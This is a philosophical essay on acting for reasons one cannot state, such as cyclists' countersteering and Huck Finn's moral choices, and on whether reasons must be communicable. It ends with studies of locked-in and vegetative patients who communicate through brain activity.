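# Acting Skilfully Without Being Able to Say Why: Tacit Knowledge and the Communicability of Reasons

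## What is the difference between having a reason, acting for it and being able to state it?

People often choose well without being able to say why. Philosophers of action ask what it takes to have a reason and to act for it, and whether something that nobody could ever put into words can be a reason. Epistemologists who study skill ask whether the ability to choose well without being able to explain the choice counts as knowledge, and many of them call it tacit knowledge. Both inquiries bear on whether someone who cannot give reasons can still act reasonably or skilfully.

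Most cyclists, for example, believe that they go right by turning the handlebars to the right. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, explains why they are mistaken. Turning the bars into the corner would make the bicycle skid, so the rider has to lean into the turn, and normally does this by briefly turning the bars to the left. Children learn this technique, called countersteering, when they learn to ride, and most riders never find out that they do it. The habit becomes noticeable when an experienced cyclist first rides a tricycle, which cannot lean. To go right, the rider turns the bars left as usual, and the tricycle goes left.

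The rider has a reason to turn the bars left, because this produces the lean, as it did long before anyone had worked out the mechanics. The rider plausibly turns them left *for* that reason, though the philosopher Gilbert Ryle classed such movements as reflexes. But the rider can't state the reason, and most riders would confidently state something false.

The same rider can say "I'm turning right because the shop is down there". Raz argues in *Reasons* that drivers brake, signal and turn the wheel more or less automatically, often without being aware of it, but that these acts are still intentional because the overall purpose of getting somewhere governs them. So a person may be able to explain the journey but not the movements that make it up.

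### Having a reason and acting for it

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent is aware of it. Gardner and Macklem (2002), in *Reasons, Reasoning, Reasonableness*, use an example to defend the claim that the agent need not be aware of the reason. A stalker has sent a television presenter a letter bomb. The police know this and have failed to intercept it, but she doesn't know about it. The police clearly have reason to warn her, and to warn people is to draw their attention to reasons they already have. If she acquired her reason to leave the post alone only on hearing about the bomb, there was nothing to warn her of before the call, which is absurd. Her reason must therefore be the bomb itself, and she has that reason even before she knows about the bomb.

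Suppose she leaves the post unopened that morning because she is late for work. She has done what the reason supported, but only by luck. On Gardner and Macklem's account she was not justified, because justification requires both reasons that support the action and an agent who acts for one of them.

An agent's operative reason is the consideration for which the agent acts. The term is T. M. Scanlon's; *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* points out that most writers say "motivating reason". Operative and normative reasons can differ even when the agent knowingly does the right thing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it. But the Chancellor is corrupt and introduces it because it will help her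 husband's low-sugar drinks company, so she conforms to the good reason without acting for it.

Harder cases arise when the agent has the relevant consideration in mind. Blake-Turner (2022), in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, describes Diana, who has drafted a scathing email that she does not intend to send. She thinks how good it would feel to send it, and the thought makes her finger tremble with excitement and click "send". The thought caused the sending, but she did not send the email for that reason or any other. Geri, a bomb disposer in the same paper, does act for a reason. Geri cuts the blue wire because it is blue, and on this type of bomb the blue wire is the right one to cut. But Geri believes that cutting any blue wire will defuse any bomb, and would have cut the blue wire even on a bomb that this would set off. Geri therefore acts for a good reason but still succeeds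 by luck.

Geri lacks reasons-responsiveness, a pattern in which an agent's choices change as the relevant reasons change. The cyclist on the tricycle is partly similar, because he keeps turning the bars the old way after the reason for it has gone. But Holton calls countersteering non-accidental because riders learn it and perform it reliably when they need it. Presumably they learn it because it works, whereas Geri's rule about blue wires has no such history. So the rider does respond to the reason, though mostly through training and only clumsily in the moment.

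Acting for a reason does not require thinking it through first. Gardner and Macklem compare a pedestrian who leaps out of the path of a speeding lorry from raw fear with one who stays in the road deliberating. The leaper acts for a reason and is, all things considered, the more rational of the two. Raz (2008), in *Reason, Reasons and Normativity*, explains how people can act for reasons instinctively. Experience teaches them to respond to reasons without reflection, but these responses draw on past reflection, and people's rational powers remain available to correct mistakes.

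It is harder to settle whether acting for a reason requires being able to *state* it. On one account that Blake-Turner sets out, to act for a reason is to manifest a disposition to treat some consideration as a normative reason. People with this disposition tend to cite the consideration when asked, and to stop acting on it when they learn that it is false or irrelevant. If the tendency to cite is made essential, inarticulate agents never act for reasons, by definition. Yet an agent might well have the tendency to stop without the tendency to cite, and it is not obvious why lacking one should matter more than having the other.

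### Four ways a report can fail

Report capacity is the ability to state one's operative reasons correctly, in any medium. In ordinary adult life it accompanies action so regularly that people take it for granted. According to *Two kinds of purposive action*, when we act for reasons we know that we could explain ourselves if we had to, and it can be disturbing to find ourselves acting without quite knowing why. People can also report their operative reasons correctly when those reasons are not good ones. Othello can correctly state his reason for killing Desdemona, that she has been unfaithful, but it is false and so is not a normative reason for anything.

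In the simplest case, someone can't state a reason because they have no means of communicating it. A diver thirty metres down feels a pain in one ear and knows that this is a reason to go up. The diver has a good reason and understands it, but can't express it with a mouthpiece in and both hands on a rope.

Other people lack the words or the concepts. Holton quotes Mark Twain's memory of seeing, at the age of ten, a man kill a slave by throwing a lump of iron ore at him for doing something awkwardly. It seemed to the boy somehow wrong, "though why wrong I was not deep enough to explain". He knew the relevant facts, including how trivial the supposed offence was, but growing up in a town where preachers taught that God approved of slavery, he lacked a way to turn them into an explanation. Twain was recalling this as an adult, and his account may be tidier than the experience was.

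The cyclist lacks access to whatever guides the hands, and cannot find out what it is by looking inward. Holton coins the phrase "moral blindsight" for a supposed ethical version of this, after the patients who respond to things in front of them while apparently unaware of seeing them. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder find an example in Twain's Huckleberry Finn. On their reading, Huck protects Jim, who is escaping from slavery, for the right moral reasons while believing that it is wrong. Holton disagrees, pointing out that in the version Twain prepared for public readings, Huck cannot tell whether he is doing right or wrong, which is confusion rather than blindness. Holton also readily accepts that riders do not notice a flick of the handlebars, because it happens too fast. But Huck notices his decision and can reflect on it, so a complete failure of access would need some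 special explanation.

There may also be intermediate cases. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* proposes that someone like Huck can appreciate a consideration as a moral reason through a feeling, without explicitly believing that it is one. Such a person would have some access to the reason, but not in a form they could readily report.

Finally, a person may be unable to state a reason because there was none. The Stanford Encyclopedia adapts Warren Quinn's example of someone who turns on a radio simply from a disposition to do so and sees nothing to be said for it. In Raz's draft, a hypnotist makes a man called Jamie believe something. The hypnosis explains his belief but is not a reason for it. *Beyond rationalism how reasons explain action* describes a milder case, in which the agent says there was no reason to prefer A to B or B to A, "and we did A". Gardner and Macklem imagine a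 woman choosing between *Casablanca* with her father and tennis with her brother. She has good reasons for each but may have none for choosing one *over* the other, and learning that the cinema has a fresh print need not settle the choice. If so, there is an answer to why she chose the film but none to why she chose it over the tennis, and her silence on the second question is accurate.

Each of these failures can occur without the others, and fixing one does not fix the rest. A diver with a slate and pencil can write the reason down, but a cyclist with the same tools would write down the usual mistake. A richer moral vocabulary would have helped the young Twain, but teaching the cyclist the word "countersteering" does not enable the cyclist to know by introspection what their hands are doing. A cyclist who then reads up on the mechanics can give the right explanation, though only as a bystander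 could. Even with a slate, the right vocabulary and perfect self-knowledge, the radio-switcher would still have nothing to write.

The failures can also occur together, with one exception. A person can fail to access a reason only if there is one, so the same choice cannot both have a hidden reason and have no reason. An honest person says "I don't know, I just did it" in either case, so to tell them apart one has to change the circumstances and see whether the choices change too.

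### What "can be communicated" might mean

According to the knowability thesis, something is a reason for an agent only if the agent could come to know it. The communicability thesis requires instead that someone could convey it to others. Raz comes close to the knowability thesis when he holds that a fact is a reason only if we can respond to it with our rational powers, whether or not we do so on a given occasion. Gardner and Macklem require only that it be logically possible to do what the reason supports by acting for it. Even such conditions are disputed. *Normative reasons and motivational capacities* (2024) argues against every prominent reading of the idea that reasons depend on the agent's capacity to be moved by them.

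The letter bomb does not threaten the knowability thesis, since the presenter could come to know of it and the police are about to tell her. A harder case is Nate, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, who loves successful surprise parties and hates spoiled ones. If a party is waiting at his house, that looks like a reason for him to go home. A friend can explain this reason to everyone except Nate, because learning what it is would destroy it. The friend can tell Nate only that he has a very good reason to go. The reason can therefore be communicated to others although Nate cannot know it, so the two theses can have different implications for the same case. Some philosophers reply that the party makes it good for Nate to go home without being a reason *for him* to go.

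Much depends on what "could" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone sitting in an office, several miles from their car. In one sense they are able to drive, because they have the skill, but in another they are not, because they have no opportunity. "Can be communicated" is ambiguous in the same way, and in some further ways. The table shows how four readings apply to three of the cases above, with the presenter considered as she is before the police ring.

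| The reason counts as communicable if… | Presenter's bomb | Diver's ear | Cyclist's countersteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent can convey it now | no | no | no |
| the agent could convey it if speech were restored | no | yes | no |
| a better-informed observer could convey it | yes | no | yes |
| anyone could convey it by any means, including pointing and demonstration | yes | yes | yes |

The strongest test requires the agent to convey the reason now, and a communicability thesis that used it would rule out all three reasons. The weakest requires only that someone convey the reason by some means, since any reason that passes one of the other tests passes this one too. The restored-speech and informed-observer tests have no simple ranking. Of these two, the presenter's reason passes only the observer test, and the diver's passes only the restored-speech test, because nobody else can feel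 the diver's ear. A defender of the thesis could say that the observer need only be possible, someone who might have known what the diver knows. The observer test would then be the weaker of the two, but it would rely on an observer who may never exist.

Whether a reason can be communicated also depends on the audience. Raz observes that an explanation of laser radiation suited to university students is still an explanation when given to primary school children, though not a good one for them. So a reason does not fail the test just because one audience cannot follow it. The weakest reading has a different problem. A parent can get a child to countersteer by running alongside the bicycle and letting go, but it is unclear whether the parent has conveyed a reason or only a habit.

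Two imagined agents separate the failures more clearly than real people do. The mute-and-paralysed agent understands what is going on, weighs it and reaches conclusions about what to do, but cannot speak, gesture or move, and so cannot communicate any of this. The case isolates the inability to communicate reasons because, by stipulation, the agent could state its reasons if its speech were restored.

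The composer-picker listens to passages and reliably picks the ones that make a good piece of music, but cannot say why a passage is right. The picker can already speak freely, so restoring speech would not help. The picker lacks either the words for the reasons or access to them, and the description leaves open which. Like Huck and unlike the cyclist, the picker notices every choice. Whether a well-informed listener could supply the missing reasons depends on whether there are any.

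## Why think that reasons must be knowable and communicable?

Arguments that reasons must be knowable usually start from what reasons are for. If people reason from them and act on them, presumably people must be able to find out about them. Arguments that reasons must be communicable start from language, and try to show that only someone who can speak, or exchange reasons with others, has reasons.

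Any sensible version of the knowability thesis must allow for reasons that the agent does not know about yet, such as the television presenter's reason to leave the letter bomb alone. In a companion case, Gardner and Macklem describe an agent who believes he has a reason but does not. A man walking by the Thames after a quarrel in a pub sees some burly men coming towards him in the dark, takes them for the men he quarrelled with, and lashes out. They are German tourists looking for the Underground. He has no reason to hit them, though he has good reason to *believe* that he does, which may excuse him.

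The presenter does not know her reason, but she could come to know it. Only reasons that an agent could never learn of would count against the knowability thesis.

### Reasoning from reasons

*Can There Be Government House Reasons for Action?* (Paakkunainen 2017) defends the Deliberative Constraint, the idea that reasons for action are considerations that good deliberation takes into account. Many philosophers, including Raz, have endorsed something like it. In Paakkunainen's version, a fact is a reason of a certain strength for someone only if some course of good deliberation, open to that person in the circumstances, gives the fact that much weight.

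1. Decisive reasons can *demand* that someone act, and not merely recommend it.
2. Nothing can demand an action of someone unless they could be in some condition that would equip them to do it. Otherwise it would make no sense to criticise them for failing.
3. This condition must be one of responding rationally to the circumstances, because we do not criticise rocks, infants or involuntary twitches.
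4. The condition that best equips someone to do what their reasons demand is that of deliberating well from those very reasons.
5. So a reason that can make demands on someone must be one from which they could deliberate well.

Paakkunainen illustrates this with Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River after both engines failed. If the facts about the plane had demanded a left turn, but no rational response to those facts could have led him to make it, he might still have turned left because his arms twitched at the right moment or because he was thinking about the day's crossword. But it would be odd to say that he was *required* to turn left if he could have done so only by luck.

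The word "could" sets a weaker requirement than one might expect. The agent need not have the motivation or the information at the time, as long as good deliberation is possible for them in principle. The presenter therefore easily meets this requirement. If she opens the parcel, her innocent ignorance excuses her, but the reason existed all along.

Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason*, offers cases in which people seem to do better by not thinking about their reasons. When someone asked the real Sullenberger whether he had been thinking about his passengers on the way down, he replied "Not specifically". Their lives were surely a reason to land safely, but dwelling on them might have made him fly worse. Paakkunainen seems right to answer that the passengers' lives were a reason to attempt the landing, while the reasons for each manoeuvre were facts about the plane, which Sullenberger was attending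 to.

Rules of thumb are a harder case because they cast doubt on premise 4. A person who panics easily may do better by following a simple rule that ignores the real reasons. Paakkunainen replies that the rule helps only because this person is unlikely to deliberate well, and that they would do better still if they did, particularly when the rule gives the wrong answer. That is true more or less by definition, since deliberating well partly means giving reasons the weight they actually have. A critic can accept that deliberating well would be ideal and still doubt that every reason must be accessible to good deliberation. Perhaps it is enough if either good deliberation or a suitable rule would lead the agent to the right action. Paakkunainen rejects this mainly because a single condition is simpler than a choice of two, which is a fairly weak ground for ruling out a whole class of reasons.

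Paakkunainen also counts much more than pondering as deliberation. A driver who brakes as a child runs into the road is deliberating in this sense, because training in a complex activity makes intelligent responses fast and automatic. Weighing reasons need not involve beliefs about reasons either, and may just consist of someone's preferences shifting as they take in the facts. So even if the argument works, it does not show that agents must be able to put their reasons into words.

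### Acting for reasons

Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, starts from action instead. If something can be a reason for action, it could be somebody's reason for acting on a particular occasion, and it would then help explain what they did. Robertson (2019), in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, uses "Practicality Thesis" for the claim that you have a reason to do something only if you can act for that reason. A reason is supposed to favour a particular person's doing a particular thing, so that person should be able to do it for that reason.

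Williams wanted to show that people's reasons depend on their existing motives. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army although he hates everything about military life. If nothing Owen cares about could lead him by sound deliberation to enlist, Williams thinks that the family is wrong. Robertson points out that many philosophers who reject this conclusion still accept the Practicality Thesis. With one further premise, it also yields the knowability thesis:

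1. A fact is a reason for someone to act only if they could act for that reason.
2. People can act for a reason only if they recognise the fact that provides it.
3. So a fact is a reason for someone only if they could recognise it.

This leaves room for unknown reasons, which Williams explicitly allows. He adds that the unknown fact must bear fairly closely and immediately on the person's actions, as a bomb in the morning's post presumably does. Otherwise we say only that they *would* have a reason if they knew.

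The standard counterexample is Mark Schroeder's case of Nate, who loves surprise parties (*Slaves of the Passions*, 2007). A party is waiting for Nate in the living room, and Schroeder remarks that God would put this in the "pros" column for going in. But nobody can get Nate to go in *for* that reason, because telling him about the party would destroy the reason. Rossi (2021), in *Elusive Reasons and the Motivational Constraint*, calls this a blindspot reason, meaning that there is no possible world in which the fact obtains and Nate believes it.

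One way to save the thesis is to deny that the party is a reason for Nate to go in. Paakkunainen suggests that it may seem to be one because it is relevant in some other way. The party may be a reason for his friends to urge him to go in, or may explain why going in would be good for him. The fact that he would be glad if he went in may well be a reason for him to go, and he can know this fact without knowing about the party.

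Gardner and Macklem reach a similar verdict about an anxious man who has annoyed his friend by constantly trying to please him, and who promises to stop. Keeping the promise will please the friend, but this cannot be the man's reason for keeping it, because acting in order to please his friend would break it. Another friend at the same lunch can act on this consideration, for instance by not mentioning that the first friend looks gloomy, since hearing this would make the anxious man start trying to please him again. So a fact can be a reason for a bystander to help someone without being a reason for the person being helped, and telling that person the fact would undermine the help.

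The promise is a convincing case, but it is less clear that Nate's case should be treated the same way. Schroeder observes that if Nate loved poker, a poker game in the living room would be a reason for him to go in, and it is hard to see why a party he would love should count for less. It is even harder to deny that the person has a reason in another case Markovits discusses, in which a man has become convinced that he is James Bond. His delusion seems an excellent reason for him to see a psychiatrist, but if he could act on that reason, he would no longer be deluded.

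Sinclair (2016), in *On the Connection between Normative Reasons and the Possibility of Acting for those Reasons*, accepts that Nate has the reason but argues that he can act for it. Suppose Nate rightly trusts his friend LeTrain as a judge of his reasons. LeTrain knows about the party and says only, "You have a reason to go into the living room." Nate believes this and goes in. If there had been no party, LeTrain would have kept quiet and Nate would have stayed where he was. Good reasoning connects the party to Nate's action, with LeTrain doing the first part of it and Nate the rest. Sinclair concludes that Nate goes in for the reason that there is a party, although he does not know that there is one.

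A variant of the case counts against the reply that Nate's only reason is what LeTrain told him. Suppose LeTrain had been mistaken and Nate had found only a half-eaten pizza in the living room. Nate would naturally say that there had been no reason to come in, which would be false if the advice itself were the reason.

Rossi argues that this account of acting for a reason is too permissive. On the night before the party, LeTrain wants to get a drunken Nate home to sleep, so he calls an Uber and pretends that it will take them to another bar. Nate jumps in. LeTrain's sound reasoning about Nate's need for sleep caused this, so on Sinclair's broadest account Nate gets in for the reason that the car will take him home. But Nate gets in only because he thinks it will take him to another bar. In another case, a demon will injure someone unless Nate is surprised by a party within half an hour. LeTrain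 knows this but again tells Nate only that he has a reason to go in. If LeTrain's reason becomes Nate's, Nate deserves moral credit for rescuing a person he has never heard of.

Rossi describes the original case more simply. The party is LeTrain's reason for speaking, and Nate acts on the belief that he has some reason or other to go in. This explains everything that happens and also fits the demon case better. Williams had already noticed that people sometimes act on the word of someone they trust, or because they remember that there was a reason but not what it was. He called these cases secondary and said that in the basic case the agent has a definite consideration in mind.

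In any case, Sinclair's reply would not help the knowability thesis. It saves the Practicality Thesis by giving up the premise that people can act only for reasons they recognise, and without that premise the Practicality Thesis implies nothing about what people must be able to know. If Rossi is right, Nate's case is a counterexample to the Practicality Thesis unless we deny that the party is a reason for him to go in. So the argument from action supports knowability only for someone already willing to deny this.

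Robertson tries to avoid the problem by pointing out that people can describe one reason in many ways. Ann's reason to take her umbrella depends on the facts that it is raining, that she is going out, and that the umbrella will keep her dry. She can act for this reason while thinking of only one of these facts. Robertson argues that Nate could likewise act for his reason under a description that does not reveal the party. This would preserve a weaker version of the knowability thesis, because Nate would count as knowing his reason without knowing what made it worth going in.

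Every reason discussed so far is one that somebody knows. Sinclair compares a reason that no agent could recognise to a joke that is undetectably funny. *A theory of assessability for reasonableness* (Forcehimes 2025) describes a case close to this, in which pressing a button in front of you would confer a great benefit, but nobody can detect the benefit until someone has pressed it. It is hard to say whether you have a reason to press it. The argument from warnings does not help, because it relied on police who knew about the bomb, and here nobody could warn or advise you. But someone who pressed the button by accident would then learn about the benefit. So the verdict depends on whether the knowability thesis requires that the agent could know of the reason in time to act on it. If it does, the button gives you no reason, but without that requirement the thesis excludes very little.

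### Whether a rational response needs reasoning

Gardner and Macklem think that someone who responds to an available reason without thinking is exercising their rationality properly. They hold that the main rational capacity is the capacity to act for reasons, and that deliberation is only one of the powers that serve it. Deliberating is itself an action, so there are reasons for and against it, and one reason against it is the time it takes. This is why they think the pedestrian does better to leap out of the lorry's way in fright than to stand in its path deliberating. They consider fear justified when the facts make a frightened person more likely to react in a measured way than someone who tries to measure their response.

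Forcehimes draws the boundary in a different place, and calls anything that critical reasoning has not caused in the right way "areasonable", meaning that it falls outside the domain of reason and is neither reasonable nor unreasonable. Critical reasoning involves thoughts about what supports what, which small children and most animals cannot have.

The argument relies on pairs of cases. In one, a neurologist's device directly makes you believe that you ought to lock out your roommate, and you do it. In the other, a truthful oracle persuades you of the same thing by laying out all the evidence. It makes sense to ask whether you were reasonable in the second case but not in the first, apparently because the device bypassed your reasoning. Forcehimes applies the same test to someone who is reading beside a window at night and recoils when a face appears at the glass. The recoil is neither reasonable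 nor unreasonable. A belief that arises automatically can later be assessed as reasonable or unreasonable if reasoning comes to sustain it, but a recoil is over before anyone could reason about it.

By this standard the pedestrian's leap is presumably areasonable too, however well it served him. There are two reasons to doubt the standard. First, Forcehimes admits that an adult who believes something through wishful thinking, without critical reasoning, would be areasonable rather than unreasonable. Yet wishful thinking is one of the clearest examples of unreasonable belief, and Ludwig uses it as a stock case of irrationality in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. Second, Forcehimes argues that reasons-responsiveness cannot be what matters, because it comes in degrees, whereas being open to assessment is all or nothing. This will not persuade anyone who thinks that a child's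 choices become open to assessment gradually as the child grows.

The dispute is about how we may judge a response, not which reasons exist, so even if Forcehimes is right, the lorry is still a reason to jump. Critical reasoning is demanding, but someone could do all of it silently.

### Giving and asking for reasons

Wilfrid Sellars connected reasons with speech in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He held that to call a state knowledge is to place it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not just to describe it. Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), built on this a theory of thought as a social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone might train a parrot to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but for Brandom the parrot still has not claimed that anything is red. It does not treat "red" as following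 from "scarlet" or as ruling out "green", and it does not commit itself to anything that others could ask it to defend.

1. To have a reason is to be entitled to a claim that supports what one thinks or does.
2. Only participants in a practice of making, challenging and defending claims are entitled to any.
3. So only those who take part in giving and asking for reasons have reasons.

The first premise does not fit normative reasons, because the bomb is a reason for the presenter even though she has made no claims about it. The premise is more plausible for operative reasons. But the parrot example does not quite establish the second premise. It shows that responding reliably to red things is not enough, but the parrot may lack either conversation or the ability to draw inferences. If it lacks the ability to draw inferences, a creature that could do so privately would have what the parrot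 lacks without ever having justified itself to anyone.

Brandom also doesn't expect people to defend everything they say. People are entitled to many claims by default, until someone has good grounds to challenge them. So even full members of the practice can be entitled to claims they have never given a reason for.

### Language and thought

Donald Davidson made a stronger claim, that a creature without language cannot think at all. If acting for a reason takes thought, then such a creature cannot act for reasons either. Ludwig sets out Davidson's main argument in these steps:

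1. A creature has thoughts only if it has beliefs.
2. It has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. It has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
4. So it has thoughts only if it has a language.

Davidson defends the second premise by arguing that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of surprise, and that to be surprised is to realise that something one believed is false, which requires the concept of belief. Ludwig is not convinced, because some child psychologists report that children who can already talk go through a stage when they cannot recognise that they had a false belief. He still grants the premise, because believers are agents, agents have beliefs about which actions will have which results, and the concept of an action already involves the concept of belief.

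The third premise is the weakest. Davidson argues that having the concept of belief requires understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that the idea of a mistake is useful only to creatures that interpret one another's speech. Ludwig replies that the idea would be just as useful to a creature that corrected its own past beliefs in light of new evidence, or that wanted to explain why a dog was barking at the wrong tree.

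Davidson also uses the dog in a separate argument. We say that Rover thinks the cat went up that oak, but Davidson argues that to believe this he would need many other beliefs about cats and trees. Nothing in Rover's behaviour shows whether he has them, or whether he thinks of the cat as a cat rather than as a furry thing with whiskers. Ludwig answers that Rover's behaviour does at least rule out the belief that the cat has turned into an acorn. Rover's belief may be coarser than any English sentence and still be definite enough to explain why he waits under the tree. Ludwig also recalls the ancient story of Chrysippus's hunting dog, which comes to three roads, sniffs at two of them, and sets off down the third without sniffing. He judges Davidson's case inconclusive and concludes that language amplifies our ability to reason but is not required for it.

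Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, takes a position between these two. Bennett began by wondering why an amoeba that oozes away from a drop of acid does not show that it thinks acid is there. He came to think that creatures without language can have beliefs, but not general beliefs or beliefs about the past. As Ludwig reports the argument, only linguistic behaviour can be appropriate or inappropriate to something that is not both particular and present. If so, a creature without language might act because there is a cat in this tree, but not because cats climb trees or because of what happened last week.

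Bennett withdrew the argument in 1976, but ten years later he thought he had been too hasty. Chrysippus's dog, if the story is true, seems to be a counterexample, since the dog appears to act on the fact that it has *already* tried the other two roads. A defender could reply that the dog is responding only to the lack of a scent and the one road left in front of it. Bennett uses "rationality" for whatever mental difference sets humans apart from other animals, so his conclusion that rationality needs language does not mean that a creature without language never acts sensibly.

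Even if an argument of this kind succeeded, it would show only that anyone who acts for reasons has a language, not that they can use it to state each of their reasons. The cyclist who countersteers, for example, speaks fluently but still gives the wrong explanation of how they steer.

### Which kind of communicability the arguments support

None of these arguments shows that an agent must be able to convey a reason at the moment she has it, which was the strongest of the four readings distinguished earlier. A diver with a mouthpiece in still knows English but cannot speak, and she can nonetheless deliberate from the pain in one ear and act on it.

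The Deliberative Constraint supports the reading on which the agent could convey the reason if speech were restored, but only if people can put into words any consideration they can weigh. Paakkunainen's own broad notion of deliberation makes this doubtful, because it includes fast, trained responses that people may be unable to describe afterwards.

If Sinclair is right about Nate, the Practicality Thesis fits best with the reading on which a better-informed observer could convey the reason. LeTrain could explain the party to anyone except Nate. But the argument relies on LeTrain's knowledge of the party rather than his ability to explain it, and he gets Nate into the room precisely by *not* telling him.

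Sellars and Brandom offer the only argument in which exchanging reasons is essential. It supports the restored-speech reading, but only for the considerations on which an agent acts. The argument is about membership of a practice, and it can hardly require more than this because people remain members while they are asleep or under water. How the argument applies to the mute-and-paralysed agent depends on whether that agent ever belonged to the practice.

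Davidson's argument supports none of the four readings, because it is about which creatures can think, not which reasons they can state. In Ludwig's reconstruction, it requires only that the creature has communicated with others or potentially could. Bennett's argument about general beliefs and beliefs about the past also does not show which reasons a creature can state.

That leaves the weakest reading, on which someone could convey the reason by some means, including pointing. Sinclair claims that a reason nobody could recognise is as absurd as a joke nobody could find funny. If that is right, every reason is one that somebody could recognise, and perhaps people can at least point out to someone else whatever they can recognise. But pointing may not convey much. The composer-picker can point to the right passage every time, and a listener who looks there may still have no idea what is right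 about it.

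## Can someone who can neither speak nor move still have reasons?

Imagine a woman in a hospital bed who cannot speak, gesture or even move her eyes. A nurse has left the window open and it starts to rain. The woman hears the rain, remembers that her letters are on the windowsill, and concludes that somebody ought to shut the window. Nobody in the room knows that she is thinking anything.

The agent who can neither speak nor move is a constructed example, not one taken from any particular philosopher. How much the example proves depends on her history. She may have spoken for forty years before she was paralysed, or she may never have learned a language. In the most extreme version, she belongs to a species that has never had any outward behaviour.

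### A speaker who becomes paralysed

Real people come close to the first version. In locked-in syndrome, damage, usually to the brainstem, paralyses almost the whole body, but the patient stays conscious and can still blink or move their eyes up and down. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby wrote a memoir in this condition by blinking when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the letter he wanted. Nachev and Hacker (2010), in *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state*, reject some well-known claims about hidden thought in unresponsive patients, but they accept that the book shows Bauby had his full mental powers. Schnakers and colleagues (2008) adapted standard tests of memory, attention and other abilities so that ten locked-in patients could answer with their eyes. Those with damage only to the brainstem did about as well as healthy people.

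Drugs can produce a similar state for a short time. Topulos, Lansing and Banzett (1993) completely blocked the signals from nerves to muscles in volunteers who were awake. The volunteers must have kept some way of signalling, because they answered questions promptly, worked through a branching questionnaire, and noticed and corrected the experimenter's misunderstandings of their answers. They later remembered what had happened in the room. The paralysis had no noticeable effect on their thinking.

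So people can lose nearly all means of expression and still weigh reasons. The woman in the bed is therefore a counterexample to the strictest reading of the communicability thesis, on which the agent must be able to convey the reason now. The diver was one too, but she can convey her reason once she surfaces, while the woman may never be able to.

A defender of the thesis will reply that she still has the ability to explain herself and lacks only the means to use it, just as someone who is miles from their car still knows how to drive. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner describes a basic kind of responsibility that consists in the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself, and the woman seems to have that ability. If a doctor cured her paralysis, she could say straight away that the rain was getting at her letters.

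This is a good reply, but it saves only the restored-speech reading, which does not require anyone ever to hear the reason. The woman can learn of new reasons after she becomes paralysed, think about them for years, and die without telling anybody. The reply does very little for anyone who accepted the communicability thesis because they thought reasons exist only where people exchange them.

The reply also works only if the ability has survived. As Nachev and Hacker point out, an injury that destroys one power may or may not destroy another. Someone who cannot speak may understand everything or nothing. If the woman's stroke also destroyed her knowledge of language, curing the paralysis would not enable her to state her reasons.

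### How anyone could tell

Owen and colleagues (2006) scanned a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative after a road accident five months earlier. People in a vegetative state sleep and wake, but do nothing that is clearly voluntary. The researchers asked her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house, for thirty seconds at a time. In healthy volunteers, the two tasks produce different patterns of brain activity. Her brain produced the same two patterns, and the researchers concluded that she had understood the instructions and decided to cooperate.

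Monti and colleagues (2010) then tested 54 patients, of whom 23 had a vegetative diagnosis and 31 were minimally conscious, showing slight or intermittent signs of awareness. Five patients, four of them with a vegetative diagnosis, could produce the patterns on request. The researchers asked one man yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and the house for the other. His scans matched the correct answer for five of the six questions and showed almost no activity in the relevant areas for the sixth.

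The largest study so far (Bodien and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 353 adults at six centres who were tested with brain scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60, or a quarter, followed them on at least one of these tests.

Nachev and Hacker object that although imagining tennis produces a certain pattern of brain activity, Owen cannot infer from that pattern that someone is imagining tennis. The supplementary motor area, which responds when people imagine tennis, also responds when they imagine other actions, watch someone else act, or hold back from acting. Nachev and Hacker also describe patients with damage to the parietal lobe who fail to notice an object on one side when another appears on the other side, although their visual areas still respond strongly to it. If these patients had been unable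 to answer questions, a researcher who relied on scans would have concluded that they saw the object.

Nachev and Hacker also do not accept that the patient chose to cooperate. Nobody had tested whether she could refrain, and in her case refusing would have looked exactly like being unable to do the task. She might have been what they call an "asymptotic perseverator", who automatically repeats whatever activity the last instruction set off until the next instruction comes. They add that a test needs a known error rate, which nobody can work out for patients who have no behaviour to check the test against.

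The case of the man whom Monti and colleagues questioned resolves much of this. Mere repetition cannot explain his results, because the questions did not tell him which scene to imagine, and the right scene depended on his father's name. Someone guessing would get five out of five right only once in 32 attempts. Nachev and Hacker discount even six correct answers of this kind because a simple computer program could give them. But somebody would first have to program in the father's name and which response meant yes. The man had to understand the question, remember the fact and apply an arbitrary code that he had just learned. This is much less than writing a memoir, and Nachev and Hacker are right that it shows nothing about his wider abilities, but he still imagined one scene rather than another because of what he knew.

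The study by Bodien and colleagues also helps estimate how often the tests are wrong. It included 112 patients who visibly followed commands, and only 43 of them (38%) passed the imaging or electrical tests. So the tests miss most patients who are known to understand, and a patient who fails them may well be thinking. How often a patient passes without thinking is much harder to measure, for the reason Nachev and Hacker give.

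Nachev and Hacker allow that a patient who could not even blink might communicate in a code made of brain activity. Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) report such a case, a man in his thirties with motor neurone disease who had lost reliable control even of his eyes. Surgeons placed electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement, and he learned to raise and lower the pitch of a tone by changing his brain activity. He used this to choose letters at about one a minute, and asked for soup and for an album by the band Tool. *PLOS Biology* had earlier retracted a paper by some of the same researchers on yes-or-no answers from patients in this state, which is a reason for caution. But lucky guesses are far less likely to produce an intelligible request than a few correct yes-or-no answers, and Nachev and Hacker also say that spelled words are better evidence.

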